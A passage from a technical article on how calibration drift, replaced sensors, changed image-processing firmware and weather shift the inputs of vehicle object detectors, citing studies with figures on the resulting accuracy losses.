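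*Temperature Compensation Method for Digital Cameras in 2D and 3D Measurement Applications* found hysteresis, meaning that the deformation at a given temperature depends on the camera's thermal history, such as whether it was warming or cooling. This limits how well a table of corrections for each temperature can compensate for drift. The drift also depended on the camera's orientation to gravity, so a table made for one mounting position was very inaccurate for another.

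Figures for automotive lidars are harder to find. In *Accelerated Real-Life (ARL) Testing and Characterization of Automotive LiDAR Sensors*, Kettelgerdes, Hillmann and colleagues (2023) suggest that this is because manufacturers treat degradation data as sensitive and lidars are too expensive for most researchers to wear out on purpose. They built a test bench that cycles three short-range Continental lidars between −10 and 85 °C, one cycle every six hours. At every 5-degree step, the bench turns the lidars past calibration targets and records data for recalculating their intrinsic values. The paper describes the bench and leaves the ageing results to later work. Possenti and colleagues cite a 2026 study by the group that built the bench, on the geometric stability of solid-state lidars over temperature and lifetime. Wan and colleagues found no significant lasting change in cameras after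 thermal cycling, but that result does not show how far the values move while a sensor is hot.

A radar finds the direction of an object by comparing the phase of the echo, its position within the wave cycle, at several antennas. For two antennas half a wavelength apart:

phase difference = 180° × sin(direction)

If heat adds 3 degrees of phase to one radar channel, an object straight ahead appears about 1 degree to the side. At 77 GHz, that phase shift corresponds to only 0.03 mm of extra path. The same phase error produces a smaller angle error in radars with more widely spaced antennas. Harter, Ziroff and colleagues (2015), in *Error analysis and self-calibration of a digital beamforming radar system*, conclude that temperature drift and ageing can make such a radar miss targets or report false ones, so they have the radar calibrate itself.

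### Windscreens and workshops

In many cars, the forward camera is mounted on a bracket attached to the windscreen. Replacing the windscreen also replaces the bracket and slightly changes the curvature of the glass. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists windscreen distortion among the factors that degrade camera data.

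The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, contacted more than 3,000 owners of cars with front crash prevention, blind spot detection or driver-assistance cameras. Most had never needed a repair to these features. Of the nearly 500 who had, about half reported problems afterwards, according to IIHS's *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* (2023). The share was about two-thirds for repairs that included a new windscreen, nearly three-quarters for repairs after crash damage, and less than half for other repairs.

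Owners whose repair included a calibration reported more problems. IIHS concludes that workshops are struggling with calibration, which can require a large space, special training and expensive equipment, and differs between makers. But workshops calibrate when they have removed a sensor or when a feature is already malfunctioning, so these were probably harder cases to begin with. Autobody News' *IIHS Research Scientist* also notes that a self-reported survey of this size cannot show how widespread the problem is. Owners can report only the problems they notice, and few would notice if their car placed a vehicle 100 m ahead in the wrong lane.

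Subaru and Honda crash avoidance systems reduced insurance claims by about as much in cars more than five years old as in newer ones, according to a Highway Loss Data Institute analysis cited by its affiliate, IIHS. This suggests that severe drift is not widespread, since it should have reduced the benefit in older cars. Small drift might not have reduced the benefit, because half a degree matters little in a low-speed collision at short range.

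Test drives, each involving only one or two cars, show that small camera misalignments can disrupt driver-assistance systems. FenderBender's *IIHS Research Shows Risk of Uncalibrated ADAS Tech* describes a Honda Civic with a camera 0.4 to 0.6 degrees out of line, whose lane-departure warning sounded when the car appeared to be in the middle of its lane. I-CAR's *Even One Degree Can Cause ADAS Failure* (2017) reports another IIHS test of a Honda, in which a replacement windscreen with the camera bracket 1 degree off delayed automatic braking and produced bad lane readings.

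The stored calibration values can also be wrong when the camera has not moved. A workshop typically calibrates a camera by having it view a target board at a known position, and if the floor slopes, the software may record the slope as part of the camera's pitch. Honda allows a slope of at most 1 degree, but most of the dealership floors its staff visited did not meet that limit, according to Autobody News' *Automakers*. Honda then drove a new Civic at a braking target, and it stopped in time on all ten runs. After the camera was calibrated on a floor with a 1.5-degree slope, emergency braking did not engage and the car hit the target, according to Caliber's *Why Calibration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Technology is Mandatory*. Caliber is a repair chain with a commercial interest in calibration, but the geometry makes the result plausible. With a pitch error of 1.5 degrees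 in the unfavourable direction, a camera 1.4 m above the road would calculate that everything touching the road beyond 53 m is at or above the horizon, where this method of judging distance gives no answer.

### Recalibration while driving

Some systems check and correct their own calibration on the road, without target boards. A common method for a camera and a lidar works as follows:

1. The software starts with the stored values and selects a scene with enough visible structure.
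2. It finds edges in the lidar data, where the distance jumps between neighbouring points, and edges in the image, where the brightness jumps.
3. It projects the lidar edges into the image with the formula above and measures how far each one falls from the nearest image edge.
4. It changes the three rotation and three position values slightly and keeps any change that reduces the total mismatch, until no small change helps.
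5. It compares the result with those from other scenes. If the correction is plausible, it replaces the stored values, and if the sensor has moved too far to correct, it raises an alert.

Other methods replace steps 2 to 4 with a neural network that estimates the correction directly. Developers train it on examples made by adding known errors to a correct calibration.

Under good conditions, calibration is accurate enough for driving. *MODISSA* (2021) reports that the lidar angles on an experimental vehicle were accurate to within 0.1 degrees, or 17 cm at 100 m, after a calibration drive. *RC-AutoCalib* (2025) started with random, incorrect calibration values for a radar and a camera, corrected them automatically for each image, and ran an object detector. The detector's mAP was 0.27% lower than with the true calibration.

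Scenes with few edges, such as bare tunnels and empty roads, give little to match. A row of lamp posts is also insufficient, because sliding the lidar points up or down a post barely changes the mismatch, which leaves the pitch undetermined. *Thermo-LIO* (2026), which calibrates a lidar and a thermal camera for inspecting structures, therefore requires edges that run in several directions and are spread evenly across the view. Detecting position errors also requires nearby objects. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sideways shift of 5 cm moves a point by 5 pixels at 20 m but by 1 pixel at 100 m.

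Comparing two sensors also does not show which of them has moved. Tahiraj and colleagues note that existing methods always correct the lidar, which can make matters worse when the camera has moved instead. And if both sensors share a mounting that bends, they still match each other even though both have moved. *Pre-Flight Calibration of the Mars 2020 Rover Mastcam Zoom (Mastcam-Z)* reports an extreme example from the Mars rover Perseverance. In chamber tests before launch, a temperature change of 30 °C shifted the pointing of the rover's two mast cameras by about 1 degree while they stayed aligned with each other.

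FlowCalib therefore checks the lidar against the vehicle's own motion. When a car drives straight ahead, fixed objects should move straight back in the lidar data. If the lidar has a yaw error of 0.5 degrees, they also appear to slide 9 cm sideways for every 10 m driven. Tahiraj and colleagues trained a network to recognise such patterns and tested it with injected errors:

| True state of the lidar | Share classified correctly |
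|---|---|
| Aligned, within 0.4° | 74% |
| Error of 0.5 to 1° | 80% |
| Error of 1 to 2° | 80% |
| Error of 2 to 5° | 90% |

The network raised a false alarm on about one in four aligned samples, so a vehicle would have to combine many samples before acting. When only the pitch was wrong, the network detected the error in 25% of samples, compared with 96% for yaw alone. A pitch error moves all points up or down in much the same way, which leaves no distinctive pattern. The method also discards ground points, which other methods use to measure pitch, so the approaches could complement each other. The test used the dataset's human-made labels to remove moving objects, but a car in service would have to identify them itself.

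A wrong correction is worse than none if the software relies on it. *FGSCalib* (2026) calibrates stationary sensors using passing traffic and pedestrians as a reference. It reduced its largest error on real data from 142 to 56 cm, but it cannot reliably detect its own failures. Its camera images and lidar sweeps were up to 103 milliseconds apart, and in that time a car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m, which looks like a calibration error. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) proposes accepting a correction only when a confidence check supports it. The paper tests this under injected drift, but an extension to odometry, the continuous estimation of the vehicle's own movement, gave a negative result.

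### Longer distances on rails and in the air

The same angular errors matter more on a train because it has to detect obstacles further away. At 690 m, the braking distance from 120 km/h calculated earlier, an error of half a degree shifts an obstacle's apparent position by 6 m. Parallel tracks are typically about 4 m apart, so this is enough to place an obstacle on the next track instead of the train's own. Even the 0.1 degrees that the MODISSA vehicle achieved would leave an error of 1.2 m. That vehicle also calibrated best on winding drives with stable satellite positioning, conditions that a train lacks on straight track or in a tunnel. The rails may compensate for this, because on straight track they appear to meet at a point in the image whose position gives the camera's yaw and pitch.

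For an aircraft on approach, the effect of a camera error depends on how the software calculates the aircraft's position. If it measures the angle to the runway and adds the camera's stored pitch, a half-degree error in that pitch causes a height error of 17 m at 2 km, where the aircraft should be about 105 m up on a standard 3-degree approach. If it works out the position from the shape of the runway in the image, the mounting angle has no effect, but a 1% error in focal length causes a distance error of about 20 m at the same range. An unheated camera may descend from −50 °C at cruising altitude into warm air within half an hour, so its focal length could still be changing during the landing.

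## Replaced cameras, lidars, image processors and firmware

Replacing a worn camera can change the images that the model receives, even if the new camera is perfectly aligned. A camera's specification typically covers its resolution, frame rate, field of view and dynamic range, but two cameras that match on all of these can still produce different pixel values for the same scene.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *RAWild*, list several differences between cameras that arise in the sensor itself. The colour filters let through different bands of light, the response curves bend differently near the brightest values, and the stored readings may have 10 bits (1,024 levels) or 24 bits (almost 17 million). They trained a detector on raw readings and then varied the colour of the light, the exposure and the bit depth separately. Accuracy fell sharply in all three cases once the input departed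 from the training conditions. The objects and their correct labels stayed the same, so this is covariate shift.

Operators can hardly avoid fitting new models of parts, because trains and airliners often run for 30 years or more and few electronic parts stay in production that long. When a maker discontinues a camera, the operator can buy a last stock of spares or fit a successor. If a railway has 200 trains with four cameras each, and 3% of the cameras fail every year, it would need 480 spares for 20 years. It would have to order them before it knew the true failure rate, and they would age on the shelf. If it fitted a successor instead, it would run two kinds of camera side by side for years.

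### From raw readings to a picture

Cameras with identical sensors can also produce different pictures, because the settings of their image signal processors (ISPs) can differ. *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* (Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues, 2019) calls ISP configuration the key factor controlling image quality for computer vision. Processing typically starts with demosaicing. Each pixel sits under a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. The ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in the picture are estimates. A different demosaicing algorithm changes these estimates mainly at fine edges and patterns, where it can leave coloured fringes.

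The ISP then applies gain, multiplying the readings to brighten dark images and balance colours under different lamps. Gain amplifies noise along with the signal, and it can push bright areas past the highest value the format can store, which erases their detail. According to Liu and colleagues, the gain a colour channel needs can vary by a factor of three or more between light sources and sensors, so a change to the automatic white balance can tint the whole image.

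Noise reduction averages each pixel with its neighbours. A common version, the bilateral filter, gives little weight to neighbours of very different brightness. This preserves strong edges but blurs weak ones, so at a high setting a person in a dark coat may merge with the hedge behind them.

Colour correction compensates for the sensor's filters by mixing the three channels:

corrected red = a·red + b·green + c·blue

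Similar formulas give green and blue. Liu and colleagues put the mixing terms (b and c here) at no more than 10 to 20% of the main term. A saturation setting then makes colours more or less vivid, and at zero the picture is grey.

Gamma correction brightens the dark parts of the picture to suit human vision:

output = input^γ

Gamma correction computes output = input^γ, where input and output both run from 0 to 1 and γ is usually about 0.45. Suppose a coat registers at 1% of the maximum reading and the wall behind it at 2%. On the usual output scale of 0 to 255, their values are 32 and 44, 12 levels apart. If a firmware update raises γ to 0.6, the values become 16 and 24, only 8 levels apart, giving the detector less contrast.

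The chain ends with sharpening:

output = image + k × (image − blurred image)

The difference in brackets is large only at edges. A higher k makes outlines stand out, but it also adds thin light and dark halos around objects and amplifies noise left from the earlier steps.

A firmware update can change any of these settings or replace the algorithm behind one. An ISP often has tens to hundreds of adjustable parameters, which experts set largely by eye (Molloy, Deegan and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*). The chips typically give access to the settings but little information about the algorithms, so keeping the same settings after an update does not guarantee identical pictures. Engineers may also update the firmware for reasons unrelated to detection, because ISPs in cars have to supply a picture for people as well as input for the software (Li, Cheng and colleagues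 at the carmaker Li Auto, 2026, *UniISP*). An engineer who improves the colours on the dashboard display may therefore change the detector's input without meaning to.

### Detectors under different image settings

To measure such effects, Molloy and colleagues collected 580 raw images of cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a car park. They processed the images repeatedly with open-source ISP software, changing one step at a time, and ran 14 detectors on every version. The detectors had been trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and the researchers did not retrain them, so the results show how much performance existing detectors lose when the image processing changes.

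Small departures from the default settings had little effect on accuracy, which declined gradually as the departures grew. Changes to contrast caused the largest losses, followed by sharpening, noise reduction and gamma, while the choice of demosaicing algorithm mattered least. This ranking partly reflects how far the researchers changed each setting. For example, they rotated the hue by up to 300 degrees, which turns red objects into other colours and is a far larger change than a faulty white balance would cause.

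Most of the additional errors were missed objects, starting with small ones. As noise reduction increased, the average precision lost to missed objects rose from 24.7 to 39.7 points for one detector, Faster R-CNN, but only from 17.8 to 21 points for another, YOLOv5m. Yet the average confidence of both detectors rose, probably because the blur removed the difficult objects and left the easy ones. An operator who used average confidence to monitor performance would have concluded that the update had helped.

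The losses might well be larger in a vehicle. COCO's photographs come from many cameras, so these detectors were trained on images with varied processing, whereas a carmaker may train on images from a single type of camera. The study also covered only daylight, when there is little noise to remove.

In *Same Scene, Different Pipeline*, Vijayakumar, Brophy and colleagues (2026) processed raw night images with 21 ISP settings and added two versions of the raw input, one with gamma correction and one without. They fine-tuned four detectors on each of the 23 versions, which gave 92 models. Because they tested each model on the version it was trained on, the results measure how well a detector can do with a given setting, not how much performance a frozen model loses when the setting changes.

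Gamma was among the more harmful changes for the frozen detectors of 2023, yet Vijayakumar and colleagues found that gamma and gain had negligible effects after retraining. A gamma curve only remaps brightness levels, so it destroys no information apart from rounding, and a network can learn the new scale. Even with retraining, the mAP of YOLOv8m varied by 26.2 points over the range of saturation tested, while that of Faster R-CNN varied by only 2.2. Both detectors worked from the same images, so lost colour cannot fully explain the gap, and YOLOv8m evidently depended on colour much more.

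Training on varied ISP settings offers some protection. Molloy and colleagues trained one copy of Faster R-CNN on default images and another on images with extreme ISP settings. The second copy did better on small objects, by more than 5 points at the most extreme contrast. But both copies began to fail at the same level of blur and declined at the same rate as it increased, because training cannot restore detail that the filter has removed.

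Developers could also leave out the ISP and train on raw readings. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that this worked about as well as the default ISP for single-stage detectors, which find and classify objects in one pass. But in tests by Liu and colleagues on images from a 24-bit Sony sensor, RetinaNet, also a single-stage detector, scored 30.4 with raw input and 41.8 with the default ISP. The 24-bit scale may explain the gap, since ordinary objects occupy only its lowest part when it also has to cover headlights and the sun. Raw images also differ more between cameras than processed images do, because an ISP converts its output to a common colour standard. Leaving out the ISP therefore removes the risk of changes in its tuning but makes replacing the sensor riskier.

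### The same cameras on another vehicle

Carmakers reuse cameras across models, and a small car carries them lower and closer together than an SUV does. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, a group largely from Mercedes-Benz, measured the effect of position alone in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025). They created CamShift, a dataset of 850 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, each recorded simultaneously by two sets of six identical cameras. One set was positioned as on a typical SUV. The other was 50 cm lower, with the front and rear cameras 90 cm closer together and the left and right ones 20 cm closer.

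Traffic, weather and light were therefore the same in both recordings. By contrast, tests across public datasets, such as those in *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), usually change the roads along with the sensors.

Embacher and colleagues trained six detectors on each layout and tested them on both. On average, mAP was 19.6 points lower when the training and test layouts differed than when they matched. The two versions of BEVFormer lost about 7 points, and StreamPETR lost 37. The table gives the mAP on the small car's cameras after three kinds of training. The last column is for training with SUV recordings that the researchers re-rendered from the small car's viewpoint.

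| Detector | Trained on the small car | Trained on the SUV | Trained on re-rendered SUV data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| BEVFormer-S (single frame) | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |

The dataset includes the true camera positions for both layouts, so outdated calibration does not explain these losses. The problem is that a network can encode the training layout in its weights. Suppose it has learned to judge distance from a camera 1.6 m above the road, where the wheels of a car 20 m away appear 4.6 degrees below the horizon. From 1.1 m, they appear only 3.1 degrees below it, and a network still applying the old rule would place the car 29 m away. The detectors in the test made smaller errors of this kind. On the small car, those trained on SUV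 data misplaced objects by an average of 0.34 m more than those trained on small-car data.

BEVFormer lays a fixed grid over the ground around the vehicle. For each cell, it uses the camera's stored position to calculate which pixels show that spot, then collects image features from them. Moving a camera changes this calculation but not the grid. BEVDet instead estimates how far away each pixel's content is and projects that content onto the grid, so it depends on distance estimates learned from one viewpoint. BEVDet lost 12.5 points on the small car and 18.6 on the SUV.

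DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR do not use a grid. They start from a list of guesses, one for each possible object, and refine the positions in several steps. Embacher and colleagues suggest that these refinement steps adapt too closely to the training layout. PETR also adds a code for 3D position to the image features, which was meant to improve accuracy but seems to tie the network more tightly to one set of cameras. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it because the detectors differ in several ways at once, including image resolution, which was higher for DETR3D and the BEVFormer versions than for the other three.

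The researchers re-rendered the training data by fitting a neural radiance field to each SUV scene. This network learns the colour and density of every point in a scene from photographs taken at known positions, and can then render the scene from a new position. The existing object labels remain valid for the new images. Training on these images cut the average drop in score on the small car from 18.5 to 7.8 points. StreamPETR gained 27.5 points, while BEVDet gained almost nothing. Flaws in the rendering probably cause some of the remaining drop, because detectors trained and tested on rendered images scored about 5 points lower than those trained and tested on the originals.

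The method takes about an hour and a half of computation per scene, or roughly 1,000 hours for the 700 training scenes. This is much cheaper than sending out a new test car and labelling its recordings by hand. But all the scenes were simulated, and the researchers left real recordings, bad weather and fisheye lenses to later work. *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2024) had already shown in simulation that changing only the camera positions could reduce mAP by up to 67% of its original value.

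### From one lidar to another

Replacing a lidar can change the number, arrangement and brightness of the points in each scan. Suppose a lidar spreads 64 beams evenly over a vertical range of 40 degrees. At 50 m, neighbouring beams are 0.55 m apart, so about three of them hit a person 1.7 m tall. With 32 beams, the gap is 1.1 m and only one or two hit the person. Many lidars also bunch their beams near the horizon, where distant traffic appears, so two 64-beam units may aim their beams at different angles. A rotating lidar traces rings on the road, while a solid-state one may scan in rows or loops, so the same car can appear as a different pattern of points.

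Each lidar point has an intensity value that records the strength of the echo, and manufacturers use different scales. Some correct for distance, so that a white wall has the same value at 10 m and 50 m, and others do not. A network may have learned that values above 200 mean a number plate or road sign, which would be wrong on another scale.

Firmware can also change which points a lidar reports. A pulse that passes through rain or clips the edge of an object produces several echoes, and a setting determines whether the sensor reports the strongest, the last or all of them. Improving a sensor can cause a shift too. Waymo re-engineered its newest lidar to avoid distorted points near highly reflective signs, but a network trained on older recordings may have adapted to the distortion.

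The clearest evidence on beam count comes from a Bosch study, *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (Richter, Faion and colleagues, 2022). A test car with 64-beam and 32-beam lidars in alternating positions on its roof drove 7,800 km through 33 European cities. The researchers trained one network on each lidar type and tested both networks on both types. The table shows the average number of lidar points per object at which a network detected half of the objects.

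| Lidar in training | Tested with 64 beams | Tested with 32 beams |
|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 62 points | 98 points |
| 32 beams | 72 points | 70 points |

Each lidar worked best with the network trained on its own data. Performance fell far more when a network trained on the denser lidar was used with the sparser one than in the reverse case, which matters to an operator who has to accept a simpler replacement.

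The relative precision scores that Richter and colleagues report can be used to separate the effect of a new lidar's point count from the effect of its mismatch with the old network. An operator who replaced the 32-beam lidar with the 64-beam one would gain 11% in average precision with the old network and about 19% after retraining. An operator who went from 64 beams to 32 would lose 20% with the old network and still about 15% after retraining. Only about a quarter of that loss therefore comes from the mismatch, and the rest comes from having fewer points.

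Vehicles also differ in where they carry their lidars. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025), a paper from the Japanese company TIER IV, compares a robotaxi with a robotic bus. The taxi has one 128-beam lidar on its roof and smaller ones around it. A roof unit on a tall, box-shaped bus would leave blind spots along the sides, so the bus has its lidars at the front, rear and front corners. A detector trained on taxi data scored 53.1 mAP on the bus, compared with 62.0 for one trained on bus data.

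Nearly all of the difference came from buses. The taxi-trained detector scored 36.4 on them, compared with 86.6 for a detector trained on both vehicles' data, but it scored about the same on trucks and slightly better on pedestrians. Part of the apparent effect of the sensors may be due to too few buses in the taxi recordings, since adding the bus recordings to the training data also raised the score for buses on the taxi itself, from 49.7 to 66.4.

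Fine-tuning the taxi-trained detector with 10% of the labelled bus data raised its score on the bus from 53.1 to 61.8, almost level with the detector trained on the bus alone. Using labels from a larger model instead of human annotators lowered the score slightly, from 53.1 to 52.0, with losses on bicycles and pedestrians. The best result, 65.6, came from training on both vehicles' data and then adjusting only the middle layers of the network for the bus.

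### New hardware in working fleets

Waymo's change to its sixth-generation system combined most of these shifts. Waymo cut the number of cameras from 29 to 13 and lidars from five to four, according to Electrek. The new cameras have 17-megapixel sensors, so each can cover a wider view. Waymo (2020) reported a range of more than 300 m for the main fifth-generation lidar, and the company reports a range of up to 500 m for the whole new suite. It also adapts the sensor layout to each vehicle, such as the Ojai and the Hyundai Ioniq 5, and can change parts such as the cleaning equipment to suit colder climates.

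In August 2024, Waymo said it was validating the new hardware, from single components up to the complete system, on closed courses, on public roads and in simulation. The hardware had by then covered thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. Waymo reused recordings from earlier hardware generations, which it said drastically reduced the miles needed for training and validation, and it expected to remove the human driver in about half the time. Driverless operation began in February 2026, at first with employees and their guests as passengers.

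Old recordings are worth reusing because an unusual event, such as a mattress falling from a lorry, is as informative when captured by old sensors as by new ones. However, the recordings are weaker evidence about perception. Waymo calls the new system the product of nearly 200 million driverless miles, but a record built up with 29 cameras does not show how often a detector using 13 different cameras misses a pedestrian. Measuring that requires miles with the new sensors or a simulation that accurately reproduces their images. Waymo's announcements describe the kinds of test but give no detection rates for either generation.

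Automotive Dive reports that Tesla continuously collects data from its cars to improve its driving software. This data helps with a new camera only once enough cars carry it, so the first cars to carry it have the least evidence of how well the software works with it. A problem in those cars is also easy to overlook. If a tenth of a fleet has new cameras and the miss rate in those cars doubles from 2% to 4%, the rate for the whole fleet rises only to 2.2%. To detect the change, the operator has to record the hardware and firmware versions for every trip and compare miss rates between them.

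A maker that wants to keep its network's weights fixed can adjust the image signal processor (ISP) to suit the network. Alexis Lluis Gomez, who designs ISPs at the chip company Arm, explained the method to AutoSens, a vehicle-sensing conference organiser. Engineers build a software copy of the ISP that lets them trace how each setting affects the network's errors. They feed it labelled raw images from the new camera, and an optimisation program adjusts the settings. An ISP has far fewer settings than a network has weights, so tuning it takes much less data than retraining the network. Engineers then load the settings into the chips of production cars.

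Gomez says that tuning an ISP by hand for a new sensor can take months, and that the usual measures of sharpness, noise and colour do not reliably predict how well a network will perform. Arm sells such an ISP, and the interview includes no test results, but independent work supports the basic idea. Molloy and colleagues cite two projects that optimised an ISP for detection and improved average precision by 30% and 33% over manual tuning. The method cannot supply detail that the new sensor fails to record. The maker could keep the network's approved weights but would still have to test the complete system again with the new camera, because the network's input would change.

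## Weather, season and light

Weather and the time of year change a vehicle's sensor readings even if nobody changes its sensors or software. Several changes often happen together. Air and light alter the signal on its way to the sensor, as when fog reduces the contrast of a camera image. The scene itself can also look different even when the signal is clear, for example when snow covers the lane markings, the trees are bare or the shadows are long. People's behavior changes too, as pedestrians hurry along with their hoods up, drivers slow down and many cyclists stay at home.

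A degraded signal and a changed scene are both covariate shifts, because they change the input but not the correct label, as when fog obscures a pedestrian. A winter with few cyclists is a label shift, because it changes how often a class appears. Wipers, headlights and better sensors can improve the signal, but they don't address changes in the scene or in how often each class appears.

### How each condition affects each sensor

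| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Shorter range, false points from nearby droplets | Almost no effect |
| Rain | Streaks, drops on the glass, reflections from wet roads | Somewhat shorter range, fewer points from wet roads | Weaker echoes in a downpour |
| Falling snow | Flakes hide small or distant objects | Many false points from flakes | Little effect if the snow is dry, more if it is wet |
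| Low sun | Saturated pixels, stray light across the image | More background noise | No effect |
| Darkness | Noise and motion blur | Slightly better than by day | No effect |
| Glare from headlights | Saturated pixels and halos | Little effect | No effect |

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so the loss is exponential:

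share of light left = e^(−β × distance)

The coefficient β describes how dense the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which 5% of the light remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. If the visibility is 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre, and 22% of the light from a car 50 m away reaches the camera directly. The fog also scatters daylight into the lens, so the image stays bright, but the car's contrast falls to about 22% of its value in clear air. The contrast would be 74% of that value for a car at 10 m and 5% for one at 100 m.

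In fog that lets only 5% of a lidar pulse survive the trip to a car 50 m away and back, a lidar with a range of 200 m in clear air has a range of about 48 m, after accounting for the usual weakening with the square of the distance. Droplets near the lidar also return echoes, which can be stronger than the car's, so the firmware setting that selects which echoes to report can determine whether the car appears in the data. Radar waves at 77 GHz are hundreds of times longer than a typical fog droplet is wide, and they pass through fog almost unweakened.

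Rain blocks less light than fog because its water is in larger drops. A gram of water in 1 mm drops covers a hundredth of the area it covers in 0.01 mm droplets. Rain weakens radar signals more than fog does, because raindrops are large enough to absorb and scatter millimetre waves. A downpour of 50 mm an hour weakens a 77 GHz signal by roughly 19 decibels per kilometre. The echo from a car 100 m away then returns at about 40% of its dry-weather strength, and a radar that would detect the car at 125 m in dry weather detects it at about 100 m.

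In the dark, a camera collects fewer photons, and the random variation in their number becomes more visible. The signal-to-noise ratio varies with the square root of the number of photons, so reducing the light to a thousandth reduces the ratio to about a thirtieth. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects. A cyclist crossing at 5 m/s moves 10 cm during a 20-millisecond exposure, which is 10 pixels at a distance of 20 m through a lens with a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

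A low sun saturates the pixels around it. On a straight road towards the sun, the saturated patch lies close to where distant traffic appears. A road that runs exactly east to west points at the rising or setting sun around the equinoxes, so an operator can calculate the dates in advance.

### Shadows, hidden markings and shorter days

In London, the midday sun is about 62 degrees above the horizon in late June and 15 degrees in late December. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall therefore casts a shadow 0.9 m long in summer and 6.3 m long in winter. Even in a sharp winter image, a detector trained on summer images may include the shadow in its box around the pedestrian or mistake a shadow's edge for a lane marking. Bare hedges also reveal driveways and parked cars that leaves hid in summer.

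Snow hides lane markings and kerbs, and ploughs pile it at the roadside, which narrows the road. Drivers then follow the tyre tracks, which may not match the painted lanes. For software that takes lane positions from a stored map, this amounts to concept shift, because the right place to drive has changed while the map has stayed the same.

Shorter days also increase the share of driving done in darkness. In Toronto, a robotaxi service that runs from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. operates in darkness for about 6% of its hours in late June and about 44% in late December. The hypothetical detector from the first section missed 1% of pedestrians on clear days and 6% at night. If pedestrians were equally common in light and darkness, it would miss 1.3% of them in late June and 3.2% in late December, even in dry, clear weather.

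### Detectors in real rain

The measured effect of rain on camera-based detection can be small, although researchers have generally assumed that rain harms it. In *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications*, Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors trained on COCO, without retraining them, on daytime dashcam images from BDD100K, a large public driving dataset. They compared 2,903 images labelled as rainy with 27,365 dry ones. The table gives some of the average precision scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

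| Detector | Objects | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | All | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| YOLOv8m | All | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| YOLOv8x | Medium-sized | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| RTMDet | Large | 51.2 | 44.8 |

In the scores for all objects, a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half, while the other two are averages over that threshold and stricter ones.

Recall fell by only about 1% on average, but it fell by 6% for large objects (more than 96 × 96 pixels) and rose by 2% for medium-sized ones. Objects that look large are usually close to the car, so the average understates the loss for objects that leave the least time to react.

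Rain may have helped with medium-sized objects because it washed out the background more than the objects. Brophy and colleagues found that colour saturation fell by 26% in the background and 20% in the objects, and that only the background lost fine detail. A cyclist may therefore stand out better against a blurred grey street. Large objects cover more of the image, so drops on the windscreen are more likely to hide part of them. Brophy and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses because their data cannot isolate the cause.

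The comparison has weaknesses that could hide a real loss. The rainy images show different streets and traffic from the dry ones, and may contain easier scenes. The rain label covers everything from heavy rain to wet streets with no visible rainfall. The study also left out night images, in which wet roads reflect headlights and brake lights. Its results are good evidence against a large average loss in ordinary daytime rain, but little evidence about performance in a cloudburst. An earlier study by Hnewa and Radha, which Brophy and colleagues cite, found mAP drops of 2% for one detector and 5% for another.

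### Weather added by software

Because real recordings of severe weather are scarce, many researchers add simulated weather to clear images. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, applied seven effects, including fog, rain, snow and sun flare, to 100 images. They increased each effect from zero towards 100% strength and recorded the strength at which a detector's output first changed. Faster R-CNN's output first changed at an average strength of 71.9% across the seven effects, and the YOLO models' output at about 43%.

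Such a test can rank detectors, but it is a poor guide to when a vehicle should stop driving. A strength of 43% is an image-editing setting and does not correspond to a visibility in metres or a rainfall in millimetres per hour. The test also compares each detector with its own output on the clear image, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in both clear weather and fog counts as robust.

Simulated effects can also be wrong. A simple fog filter reduces contrast equally across the whole image, but real fog reduces it more for distant objects. In the fog of the earlier example, a car at 10 m keeps 74% of its contrast and a car at 100 m keeps only 5%. A uniform filter that leaves 40% therefore makes the near car too hard to detect and the far car much too easy. Better simulations avoid this error by using the distance to each pixel, which requires a lidar or a second camera.

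Rain filters draw streaks across the picture but leave the road dry and the pedestrians without umbrellas, so they imitate only the degraded signal. Brophy and colleagues point out that researchers cannot check such filters against perfectly matched real images of dry and wet scenes, because the light changes between the two pictures even if nothing in the scene moves. According to earlier work that they cite, almost all programs that remove rain from images made detection worse.

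A generative network can alter the whole scene more convincingly. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs, to turn daytime images from BDD100K into night ones. Detectors trained with the added images did better than baselines trained on 40,000 images each, with the share of real night images ranging from none to half. Xu warns that an unconstrained CycleGAN can produce images with the wrong content. It might, for instance, remove a pedestrian whose label remains in the training data, which would train the detector to identify empty darkness as a person. Pettersen and Zhu found that training on synthetic weather improved robustness at first but reduced it when they continued too long.

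### Pedestrian braking at night

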